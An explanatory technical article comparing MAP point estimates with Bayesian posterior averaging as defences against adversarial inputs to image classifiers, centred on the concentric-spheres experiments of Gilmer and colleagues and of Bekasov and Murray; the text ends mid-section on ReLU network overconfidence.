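# MAP estimates and full Bayesian posteriors under adversarial attack

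## Point estimates, posteriors and adversarial inputs

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as an image, into a probability for each of several classes. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers, often millions of them, set during training. Ordinary training produces one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and predicts by averaging over it. Both kinds of network can be very accurate on ordinary test images, but an attacker who can choose the input can often find one for which an accurate network assigns a probability near 1 to a wrong class. Researchers have disagreed since about 2017 over whether averaging helps against such inputs. It might help because the distribution over the weights provides a measure of how uncertain the answer remains given the training data, which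 a single setting of the weights does not.

### From training to a posterior

Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the training set, a list of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. The likelihood is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the labels in the training set, $p(D\mid w)=\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$. The prior, $p(w)$, is a distribution over weights that the modeller picks before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that it integrates to one:

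$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

The posterior is the distribution over weights given the data. For a neural network, it is seldom concentrated around a single set of weights. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) connects this to the fact that training the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, produces different final weights.

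The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single weight setting at which the posterior density is highest:

$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\;\bigl(\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)\bigr)$$

The denominator $p(D)$ drops out because it does not depend on $w$. Now let the prior be a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance $1/\lambda$ for every weight. Its logarithm is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ plus a constant, so finding the MAP estimate means minimising

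$$-\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers. The second is weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) gives this correspondence, and *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) concludes more generally that the usual way of training a neural network amounts to MAP estimation. With a flat prior, $\lambda$ is zero and the MAP estimate becomes the maximum likelihood estimate.

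In practice, exact MAP estimates are hard to reach in deep learning, as *laplax* (2025) notes. Many researchers use a network's trained weights as the MAP estimate, but *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out that this is an approximation unless the weight decay used in training matches the prior. This matters little for a comparison with Bayesian networks, since ordinary training produces a single point estimate either way.

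A Bayesian classifier uses every weight setting, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of their predictions is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p(y\mid x,w_n)$$

where the $w_n$ are samples from the posterior. One might expect the highest point of the posterior to be a fair summary of it. In many dimensions it need not be. A standard Gaussian in a million dimensions has its peak at the origin, yet nearly every draw from it lies about 1,000 units away. So the MAP weights can be quite untypical of the weights that the data allow, and their predictions can match the average on most inputs and differ from it badly on some.

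### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute that integral exactly for a neural network of useful size. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) approximates it with a long walk through weight space that visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the standard form for neural networks, uses gradients to take long steps, and the distribution of its samples approaches the exact posterior. HMC needs so much computation that Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights.

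Variational inference uses optimisation to find the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. The family is usually Gaussian and treats the weights as independent. In the version that Blundell and colleagues introduced, each weight has a mean and a spread, which roughly doubles the number of parameters.

The Laplace approximation models the posterior as a Gaussian centered on the MAP estimate, narrow in directions where the posterior falls off steeply and wide where it is flat. It needs no retraining, but it describes the posterior only near that estimate.

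Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time and runs the same input repeatedly, and the varied outputs serve as samples from an approximate posterior.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that variational and dropout posteriors tend to concentrate around one solution, although the true posterior of a large network has many. Both therefore understate how much the predictions of plausible networks differ.

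### Noise and ignorance

That disagreement can be measured. The entropy of a set of class probabilities, $H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two classes at 50% each give 0.69 nats. The entropy of the posterior predictive splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_w\,p(y\mid x,w)\bigr)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\,H\bigl(p(y\mid x,w)\bigr)}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

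Expected entropy is the entropy of each plausible network's prediction, averaged over the posterior. It is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels and would not be removed by more data. The rest of the predictive entropy is the mutual information between label and weights, which is large when plausible networks give different answers. It measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, interpret it as an information gain, meaning how much we would learn about the weights from the true label at $x$. They use a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty without epistemic uncertainty. A model trained on a million flips should still give heads a probability of 50%, and one more flip would hardly change its weights.

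A MAP estimate fits the same equation as a posterior with all its mass on one point, $w^*$. The average over one network is that network, so predictive entropy and expected entropy are the same number, and the mutual information is

$$I=H\bigl(p(y\mid x,w^*)\bigr)-H\bigl(p(y\mid x,w^*)\bigr)=0$$

A MAP estimate cannot express ignorance separately at any input $x$, whether $x$ is a photograph, random noise or an attacker's work, and improving its accuracy doesn't change this. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, accordingly treat the uncertainty of any learner that commits to a single hypothesis as purely aleatoric. If the network outputs 50%, that can only mean, within the model, that the labels at $x$ are noisy. An output of 99% doesn't show whether the data rule out other figures or are also consistent with them.

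Suppose a two-class classifier computes a logit $z$ and converts it to the probability of class 1 with $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose also that three weight settings, including the MAP estimate, are almost equally plausible given the data, and that they give the following values on some input.

| Weight setting | Logit | Probability of class 1 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 5 | 0.993 | 0.04 |
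| Second setting | 1 | 0.731 | 0.58 |
| Third setting | −4 | 0.018 | 0.09 |
| Mean of the three | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The MAP estimate gives class 1 a probability of 0.993, while the Bayesian average gives it 0.58. (This averages the probabilities; converting the mean logit to a probability would give 0.66.) A probability of 0.58 has an entropy of 0.68 nats, close to the maximum. Expected entropy accounts for 0.24 nats and mutual information for 0.44, so nearly two thirds of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between weight settings. If all three settings had given a logit of 0.33, the average probability and its entropy would have been the same, but the mutual information would have been zero and the input would have counted as ambiguous.

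The opposite change matters more for an attack, because averaging can reveal an error only where the plausible settings disagree. If the three logits had been 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the Bayesian classifier would have been about as confident as the MAP estimate, and just as wrong on an adversarial input.

Mutual information is still an imperfect measure. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, proved that with $C$ classes and $N$ sampled networks it cannot exceed $\log\min(C,N)$, which is zero for a single network. They also found that when the sampled networks are jointly very confident, expected entropy must be the larger part of the total uncertainty. In their experiments, mutual information's share of the total fell as the networks grew, to about 20% for the largest. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty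 Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists other defects reported in earlier work, including that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between noise and ignorance a modelling convention, since the same variation can count as either, depending on the choice of model. Mutual information is therefore exactly zero for a point estimate, but a positive value for a BNN needs more careful interpretation.

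### How an attack works

An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen in order to make a classifier fail. In the standard setting the attacker starts from an input $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as far as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y)$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation size. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\epsilon$ is usually 8/255. That is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a change people often cannot see.

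The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves the problem crudely, in one step:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x,y)\bigr)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, commonly ten to forty, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves the result back within $\epsilon$ of the original if it falls outside. Against a BNN, the attacker follows the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.

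Such small changes work because their effects on the logit add up across pixels. For example, suppose a classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.06. FGSM at 8/255 then lowers the logit by $\epsilon\sum_j|w_j|$, which is about 5.8. This reduces a logit of 5 to −0.8 and the probability of the correct class from 0.993 to 0.31.

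Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the limit causes an error. Researchers can't search all perturbations, so they report the share that survives a set of strong attacks, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can be zero even when ordinary accuracy is high. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy.

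### On the manifold, just off it, and far away

Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary along about 10 to 20 effective dimensions out of 3,072. The data manifold is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Adversarial inputs can relate to it in three ways, which are often conflated in arguments about Bayesian defences.

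Some adversarial inputs lie on the data manifold. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define these as perturbed inputs that the network misclassifies even though the original label is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They made them by training a generative model that turns a short code into an image, then changing the code instead of the pixels. The results look like other members of the class, such as a handwritten 8 without its tail. Stutz and colleagues regard them as ordinary generalisation errors found by deliberate search. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports such errors on an artificial data set of two concentric spheres, where the manifold is known exactly.

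Other adversarial inputs sit a small step off the manifold, and FGSM and PGD usually produce this kind. Stutz and colleagues tested this on synthetic letters whose manifold they knew by construction. The manifold point closest to each adversarial image was nearly always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold almost at right angles. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) forced each PGD step on CIFAR-10 images either along an estimated manifold or away from it. The attacks that moved away needed much smaller changes, which looked like faint noise. Those that stayed on the manifold altered visible content, for example by recolouring a plane and shortening its wings so that it was classified as a bird.

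It is less clear how common each kind is. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples much harder to obtain, but Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found that on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones on real data. Both groups had to approximate the manifold for real images, which may partly explain the conflict. The synthetic letters required no such approximation, so they are better evidence of whether an unconstrained attack leaves the manifold, though only for a simple task.

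The remaining adversarial inputs lie far from all data. Gal and Smith call an input adversarial if it is far from the training set and still receives a high class probability, whether or not it began as a real image. Salvatore and colleagues produced such inputs by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. High confidence far from the data is a known weakness of MAP-trained networks.

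### Correcting and flagging

A defence might label an attacked input correctly or flag it as untrustworthy. Either goal makes sense for an altered photograph of a plane, which still has a correct label. Flagging is the only sensible goal for an image of noise, because no label is correct.

Suppose that the true class in the worked example is 0. The Bayesian average of 0.58 still favours class 1, so averaging has not corrected the error. But it has raised the entropy from 0.04 to 0.68 nats, so a rule that rejects anything above 0.5 nats would catch the input. Such a rule is called selective prediction, in which the classifier answers only when its uncertainty is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The rule would also reject some non-adversarial inputs, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, because they too have high predictive entropy. A threshold on mutual information would accept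 the digit if the plausible networks agree that it is ambiguous.

Feng and colleagues caution against assuming that detecting adversarial inputs is easier than classifying them correctly. They cite Florian Tramèr's proof that a reliable detector could be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion would take an impractical amount of computation. Claims that a method detects attacks therefore deserve as much suspicion as claims that it withstands them.

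In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence, including any uncertainty threshold, and designs the attack around it. Against selective prediction, the attacker searches for a perturbation that produces the wrong label while keeping the uncertainty below $\tau$. In the worked example, this means pushing the second and third logits up towards the first until all three weight settings agree on class 1.

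## The case for the posterior on the data manifold: the concentric spheres experiment

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google trained classifiers to tell two concentric spheres apart. The spheres are the data manifold, and because they have a formula, it is possible to check exactly whether an attack has stayed on them. The task also allows an unusually clean comparison of a MAP estimate with a posterior. A model with about 500 weights can solve it, and MCMC is practical at that size.

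### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data are points in 500-dimensional space. Half lie on an inner sphere of radius 1 (class 0) and half on an outer sphere of radius 1.3 (class 1), both centered at the origin. Each point is a vector of 500 independent standard Gaussian samples, rescaled to length 1 or 1.3. The labels contain no noise, so all of a good model's uncertainty about them should be epistemic. Any sphere centered at the origin with a radius between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes perfectly, and a radius of 1.15 leaves the widest margin.

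The attack is PGD with a different constraint. It starts from a point $x$ on one of the spheres and, after every step, rescales the point to its original length:

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\;p(\text{wrong class}\mid\hat{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat{x}\|_2=\|x\|_2$$

A point's distance from the origin alone determines its class. The attack can move a point anywhere on its sphere but not off it, so the point keeps its true label and remains exactly as probable under the data distribution. Gilmer and colleagues sometimes ran the attack until the wrong-class probability stopped rising, to find a worst case, and sometimes stopped it at the first error, to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

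The main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 50 million random points. It made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but the attack still found errors on the spheres themselves, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so nearly every point was close to an error by comparison. For a network of this design, the attack found no errors up to about 60 dimensions. The average distance to an error settled near 0.7 at 100 dimensions and near 0.18 at 500.

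### One wrong coefficient is enough

The decision boundary of such a network has no simple formula. Gilmer and colleagues therefore also trained a smaller "quadratic" network, whose hidden units square their inputs. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid, and after a rotation of the axes it takes the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i x_i^2=1$$

The network predicts the outer sphere when the sum is above 1 and the inner sphere when it is below. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ depend on the weights. The boundary is a sphere if the coefficients are all equal, but the classifier can be perfect even if they are not.

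To see what it does need, take a point on the inner sphere. Its squared coordinates are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Depending on the point, it can take any value from the smallest coefficient to the largest. The classifier is right everywhere on the inner sphere only if the largest coefficient is at most 1. On the outer sphere the squared coordinates add up to $1.3^2=1.69$, so the lowest value the sum can reach is 1.69 times the smallest coefficient, and that must be at least 1. Together,

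$$\frac{1}{1.69}\approx 0.592\;\le\;\alpha_i\;\le\;1\qquad\text{for every } i$$

A single coefficient outside this interval creates errors around the corresponding axis.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on a continuous stream of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up inside the interval and no adversarial examples remained. When they trained it on a fixed set of one million points, it again made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were outside the interval. They estimated its error rate at about $10^{-11}$. (Another version of the paper gives 325 coefficients and $10^{-20}$.) They also initialized one network with every coefficient correct. Training lowered its average loss, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

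An example with round numbers shows how a classifier can be so accurate and so wrong. Let 499 coefficients equal 0.795, near the middle of the interval, and let $\alpha_1$ equal 1.2. Let the logit for the outer sphere be

$$z(x)=40\left(\sum_i\alpha_i x_i^2-1\right)$$

No coefficient is too small, so every point on the outer sphere is classified correctly. At a random point on the inner sphere, $x_1^2$ is about 1/500. The sum is then about 0.796, the logit about −8.2, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9997. For an error on the inner sphere, the sum must exceed 1:

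$$0.795+0.405\,x_1^2>1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x_1^2>0.506$$

For an error to occur, one coordinate out of 500 would have to account for more than half of the squared length. The chance of this for a random point is below $10^{-76}$, so no feasible test set would contain an error. But at the point $(1,0,\dots,0)$, which is on the inner sphere, the sum is 1.2 and the logit is 8, so the classifier assigns the point to the outer sphere with a probability of 0.9997. The attack can find this point by following the gradient towards the first axis.

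At a random point, the other 499 coefficients outweigh the bad one. Gilmer and colleagues saw an extreme case when they gave a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units a 2,000-dimensional version of the task. The network had half the hidden units it needed for a perfect boundary, but its estimated error rates were only $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer.

### How close the errors must be

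In the example the nearest error is about 0.75 away from a typical point, which is not especially close. Gilmer and colleagues proved that for a less accurate classifier the errors have to be much closer. Let $E$ be the set of inner-sphere points that a classifier gets wrong, $p$ its accuracy on that sphere, and $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Then in $d$ dimensions

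$$d(E)=O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The proof uses an older geometric result: of all error sets with a given area, a round cap is the one that lies farthest, on average, from the rest of the sphere. So it suffices to work out the distance to a cap. In 500 dimensions a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap holding 1% of the sphere therefore begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 0.10, while most points sit close to the equator. An error rate of 1% thus puts the average point within roughly 0.1 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Doubling that distance would take an error rate of about one in 600,000.

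This bound depends only on the size of the error set, so it holds for every classifier, including a Bayesian one that averages over a posterior. Averaging can still shrink the error set, or lower the classifier's confidence inside it, which the bound does not restrict.

Gilmer and colleagues were more pessimistic about detection. Most errors of an accurate classifier on the spheres lie near correctly classified points, so they saw no hope of finding a feature of adversarial points that would reveal tampering. This is a fair objection to detectors that look for traces of an attack, but posterior uncertainty does not depend on such traces. It only has to be high where the classifier is likely to be wrong.

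The geometry transfers poorly to real images. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contained 1% of the digits and was 6.59 away from the average image. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. So the amount of test error does not by itself force a digit classifier to be as fragile as that network. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also says that the sphere bound alone probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites later proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for some widely spread data distributions but can be avoidable if each class occupies a small enough part of the input space.

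### Why averaging should help

The worked example also shows why a posterior might do better than a point estimate. At a random inner point, all the squared coordinates are small, so the classifier's sum is close to the mean of the 500 coefficients. The training points are also random, and a thousand of them are enough to estimate that mean well. At $(1,0,\dots,0)$ the sum is just $\alpha_1$, which a typical training point constrains only weakly because it multiplies $\alpha_1$ by $x_1^2$, about 0.002.

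We can measure how weak this information is by comparing $\alpha_1=0.8$, which gives a perfect classifier, with $\alpha_1=1.2$, which does not, while keeping the other 499 coefficients at 0.795. Changing $\alpha_1$ from 0.8 to 1.2 moves the logit at a typical inner training point from −8.20 to −8.17. With 1,000 training points, half on each sphere, the total log-likelihood falls by about 0.005, so the training labels are about 99.5% as likely under $\alpha_1=1.2$ as under $\alpha_1=0.8$.

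A MAP estimate is a single value, and a few accidents in the training sample can put it on the wrong side. The posterior includes values on both sides. Suppose, to simplify, that it gives 0.8 and 1.2 equal weight. At the point on the bad axis, the two settings give class 1 probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.9997, which average to 0.5. The predictive entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 nats, and nearly all of it is mutual information. At a random inner point, both settings give class 1 a probability of 0.0003, so they agree. The posterior is therefore uncertain where the data leave the answer open and hardly anywhere else.

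In a real posterior all 500 coefficients vary at once, and the attacker can look for another direction in which most of the plausible settings are wrong together. The argument above doesn't rule out such a direction.

### The experiment of Bekasov and Murray

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, searched for such directions with several approximations to the posterior. Their classifier was a logistic regression on the squared coordinates:

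$$p(y=1\mid x,w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w^{\top}\phi(x)}},\qquad\phi(x)=(x_1^2,\dots,x_{500}^2)$$

This gives the same kind of ellipsoid as the quadratic network, except that its axes can't rotate. The experiment used 1,000 training points and 100,000 validation points. Each weight had a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 to allow the large weights that confident predictions on perfectly separable data require.

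Even maximum likelihood training produced a model that resisted the attack when data was plentiful, but not when it had only 1,000 points, although the validation error rate was still below $10^{-5}$. A posterior can help in the 1,000-point setting, where Bekasov and Murray compared seven methods. Each ensemble in the table consists of 1,000 weight settings, and the rows are ordered from highest to lowest worst-case error.

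| Method | Mean confidence on ordinary points | Worst error under attack | Same points, new ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Variational, hierarchical | 0.978 | 0.678 | 0.561 |
| Variational, Gaussian | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| MCMC | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| MCMC, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

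Mean confidence is the average probability of the true class on the validation set, so higher is better. The worst error is the highest probability of the wrong class that the attack could reach anywhere on the spheres. Lower is better, and anything above 0.5 is a misclassification. Bekasov and Murray filled the last column by producing a second ensemble with the same method and scoring it at the points the attack had found against the first, without running a new attack.

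The most important comparison is between the MAP estimate and MCMC, which share a model, a prior and a training set. The attack could drive the MAP estimate to 99.9% confidence in a wrong answer, but the MCMC average only to 55.8%. The corresponding entropies are 0.008 and 0.69 nats.

The worst point is still misclassified, with a probability of 0.558 for the wrong class, but it is easy to flag. A classifier that answered only when one class had a probability above 0.7 would refuse every misclassified point that the attack found. It would also refuse at most 8% of ordinary points, because their average shortfall from full confidence is 0.024 and a refused point must fall short by at least 0.3. The attack is a reasonable test of this rule because, with only two classes, raising the wrong class's probability further above one half also lowers the predictive entropy, as an adaptive attack on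 the threshold would do.

Stronger weight decay did not help the MAP estimate. Bekasov and Murray point out that the true boundary requires large weights, which the penalty shrinks. In a doctoral thesis, *Accurate and reliable probabilistic modeling with high-dimensional data*, Bekasov (2022) reworks the experiment and reports that changing the strength of the penalty made no difference until it was too strong for the model to fit the training set. Ordinary validation gives little guidance on how strong to make the penalty, because for many settings the validation loss is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero.

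### What happened when they redrew the ensemble

The value in the MCMC row falls from 0.558 to 0.205 when a fresh set of samples replaces the 1,000 that the attacker optimised against. The attacker had found a point where an unusually large share of those particular samples was wrong. Part of the 0.558 therefore reflects the finite sample and would not appear with the exact posterior.

However, 0.205 is not a worst-case figure, because an attacker could target the new ensemble directly and might do about as well as before. If the samples were independent and the attack always found the true maximum, the worst error of the exact posterior would lie, on average, between the two figures.

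The later results suggest that it lies nearer the top of that range. Bekasov used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in place of slice sampling, the MCMC method of the original experiment, and a narrower prior with a standard deviation of 10. The worst error was 0.612 for MCMC against 0.964 for the MAP estimate, so the main finding held up. But when he redrew the MCMC ensemble, the error fell only to 0.504. The new ensemble gave the two classes about equal probability at the attacked points, whereas the redrawn ensemble in 2018 had mostly been right. The reason for this difference is unclear. The weights in this posterior are strongly correlated, which slows MCMC down, and two slow chains may have explored different regions in 2018. On present evidence, it is safe to claim only that the posterior gives the two classes nearly equal probability at the worst points.

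### Why bootstrap and Laplace failed

The bootstrap is a popular way to build an ensemble without Bayesian computation. Each model is trained on a new training set drawn with replacement from the original. Textbooks sometimes present the resulting ensemble as an approximation to a posterior. In this experiment it hardly helped. The worst error was 0.961, and a second bootstrap ensemble had an error of 0.957 on the same points. An attacker who knew only the training data and the method could therefore prepare the attack in advance.

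Bekasov traced the failure by moving the weights along the directions that the attack had used and recording the training loss. The loss changed little along these directions, but its minimum was on the wrong side for the class in question, and resampling the training set did not move it much. Every bootstrap model converged to this minimum, so nearly all of them made the same mistake. MCMC also sampled weights from the other side, because they fitted the data almost as well.

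The difference is easy to compute in a simpler model. Take a linear regression with one coefficient, noise of variance 1, and a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\lambda$, and let $s=\sum_i x_i^2$ measure how much the data reveal about the coefficient. The posterior variance is $1/(s+\lambda)$. The variance of the MAP estimate from one data set to another, which is what the bootstrap tries to estimate, is $s/(s+\lambda)^2$. The ratio of the second to the first is

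$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}$$

In directions where the data are informative, the ratio of bootstrap variance to posterior variance is near 1, and the bootstrap approximates the posterior reasonably well. But the ratio falls to a hundredth when the data carry only a hundredth of the total information. The bootstrap is therefore overconfident in exactly the directions an attacker on the spheres wants to use. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) found the same kind of gap between bootstrap and posterior in simulations of penalised regression, and the gap widened as the number of coefficients grew from 20 to 200.

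The Laplace approximation failed in the opposite way. Its worst error was only 0.499, but its mean confidence on ordinary points was 0.501, so its predictions were close to chance everywhere and its uncertainty was useless as a warning. This happened because the data were perfectly separable and the prior was wide. Once the weights separate the classes, making them larger barely changes the likelihood, so the posterior is almost flat around its peak. It drops sharply only where the weights begin to misclassify training points, and the curvature at the peak does not reflect that drop.

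Even a model with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 100 and the only training point has feature value 1 and label 1. The true posterior is close to the positive half of the prior's bell curve, with about 0.6% of its mass on negative weights, which would misclassify the point. The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian centered at the MAP estimate, 7.2, and matched to the posterior's curvature there. It has a standard deviation of 35 and puts 42% of its mass on negative weights. The average probability of the correct label at the training point is 0.99 under the true posterior and 0.58 under the Laplace approximation.

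Variational inference did much better. Bekasov and Murray fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which can represent correlations between weights, and the attack reached 0.606, not far above its result against MCMC. The fit was visibly imperfect, with almost no probability on large weights, which produce the steepest boundaries and are closest to the truth. But it covered the directions in weight space well, and the direction of the weights determines which side of the boundary a point falls on.

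They then tried to repair the fit with a hierarchical model, in which one distribution governs the direction of the weight vector and another its length. This version did give some probability to large weights. Its worst error was 0.678, a little worse than before, so a better-looking approximation did not bring better protection. (The hierarchical version also changes the prior, so the comparison is not purely one of fit.)

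### A prior that knows about the symmetry

The best result came from a change to the prior. The true boundary is a sphere, so apart from the bias all the weights should be about equal. Bekasov and Murray encoded this by drawing every weight from a Gaussian with a shared, unknown mean:

$$w_i\sim N(\mu,\sigma_w^2),\qquad\mu\sim N(0,\sigma_\mu^2)$$

The worst error fell to 0.341, so the attack no longer found any misclassified point. Mean confidence on ordinary points returned to 1.000.

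The shared-mean prior works differently from the averaging described above. It makes information about the average coefficient informative about $\alpha_1$, whereas under the original prior the coefficients are independent, so learning their mean reveals little about any one of them. Because the data fix the average at around 0.8, a value of 1.2 for a single coefficient becomes implausible under the shared-mean prior. The classifier then labels the point on the bad axis correctly, while the wide prior could only make the classifier uncertain. Gal and Smith take this idea to its limit with an idealised network that has full rotational symmetry built in.

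The prior encodes more of the solution when $\sigma_w$, the amount by which weights may differ from their mean, is small. In Bekasov's thesis the worst error was 0.635 without the shared mean, 0.363 with it and $\sigma_w=10$, and 0.002 with $\sigma_w=1$. He concedes that the last setting nearly gives the model the answer. Neither piece of work reports a MAP estimate under the shared-mean prior, so it is unclear how much of the improvement requires a posterior. Some of it may not, because *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres that needs only a modest amount of data and no posterior. It relies on a feature that captures the overall geometry of the data set. Some kind of structure does seem necessary. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the outer sphere because points there are usually closer to inner points (about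 1.64 away) than to one another (about 1.84).

### How far the result reaches

The worst-case figures all come from an optimiser that may have missed worse cases. This risk is greater for ensembles than for the MAP estimate, because when individual models are extremely confident, the gradient of their averaged probability can round to zero and stall the attack. To avoid this, Bekasov and Murray optimised an easier lower bound before switching to the real objective, and they had to use much smaller steps against MCMC than against most other methods. For the thesis, Bekasov wrote a different attack, which starts with a smoothed version of the ensemble and gradually restores the original. It reached 0.612 against MCMC, compared with 0.558 for the first attack. The set-ups differ in other ways too, but two attacks ending within a few points of each other make it less likely, though not impossible,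 that MCMC only appears robust because the attacks missed worse cases.

The lower confidence on ordinary points is a drawback, though Bekasov and Murray consider it justified. A thousand points cover a 500-dimensional sphere sparsely, so a model without information about the symmetry has no basis for complete certainty between them. The shared-mean prior provides such a basis, and it restored nearly all of the lost confidence.

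A more serious limit is that every method in the table was given the squared coordinates, which let a linear model solve the problem. Bekasov's thesis tests what happens without them. He trained a network with four hidden layers on 100 million points from the spheres, then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression to the features from its last hidden layer. The attack now reached a wrong-class probability of 1.000 against the MAP estimate, the variational fit and MCMC. On CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and trucks, the same design with MCMC was 94% accurate on clean images and 4% accurate under attack, again with errors at full confidence.

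On ordinary points from the spheres, a single learned feature could separate the two classes by a wide margin, so the data left little uncertainty about how the final layer should use it. The attack changed the input so that this feature took values typical of the opposite class. All the plausible settings of the final layer then gave the same wrong answer. The error arose in the earlier layers, but the model did not represent uncertainty about them because they had only one setting.

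## The case for a partly Bayesian network far from the data

On the spheres, a posterior over the last layer alone gave no protection. The same construction, which takes little compute, does much better on inputs far from all data, where a MAP-trained classifier can assign pure noise to one class with probability near 1. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argued in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian around the MAP estimate removes the worst of this overconfidence, even if it covers only the last layer. Their argument builds on an earlier theorem about point estimates.

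### Why ordinary networks become certain far away

Many image classifiers consist of linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off. While the same ReLUs stay on, every logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. The on/off pattern changes only at flat boundaries, which divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, so the network is piecewise affine. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials.

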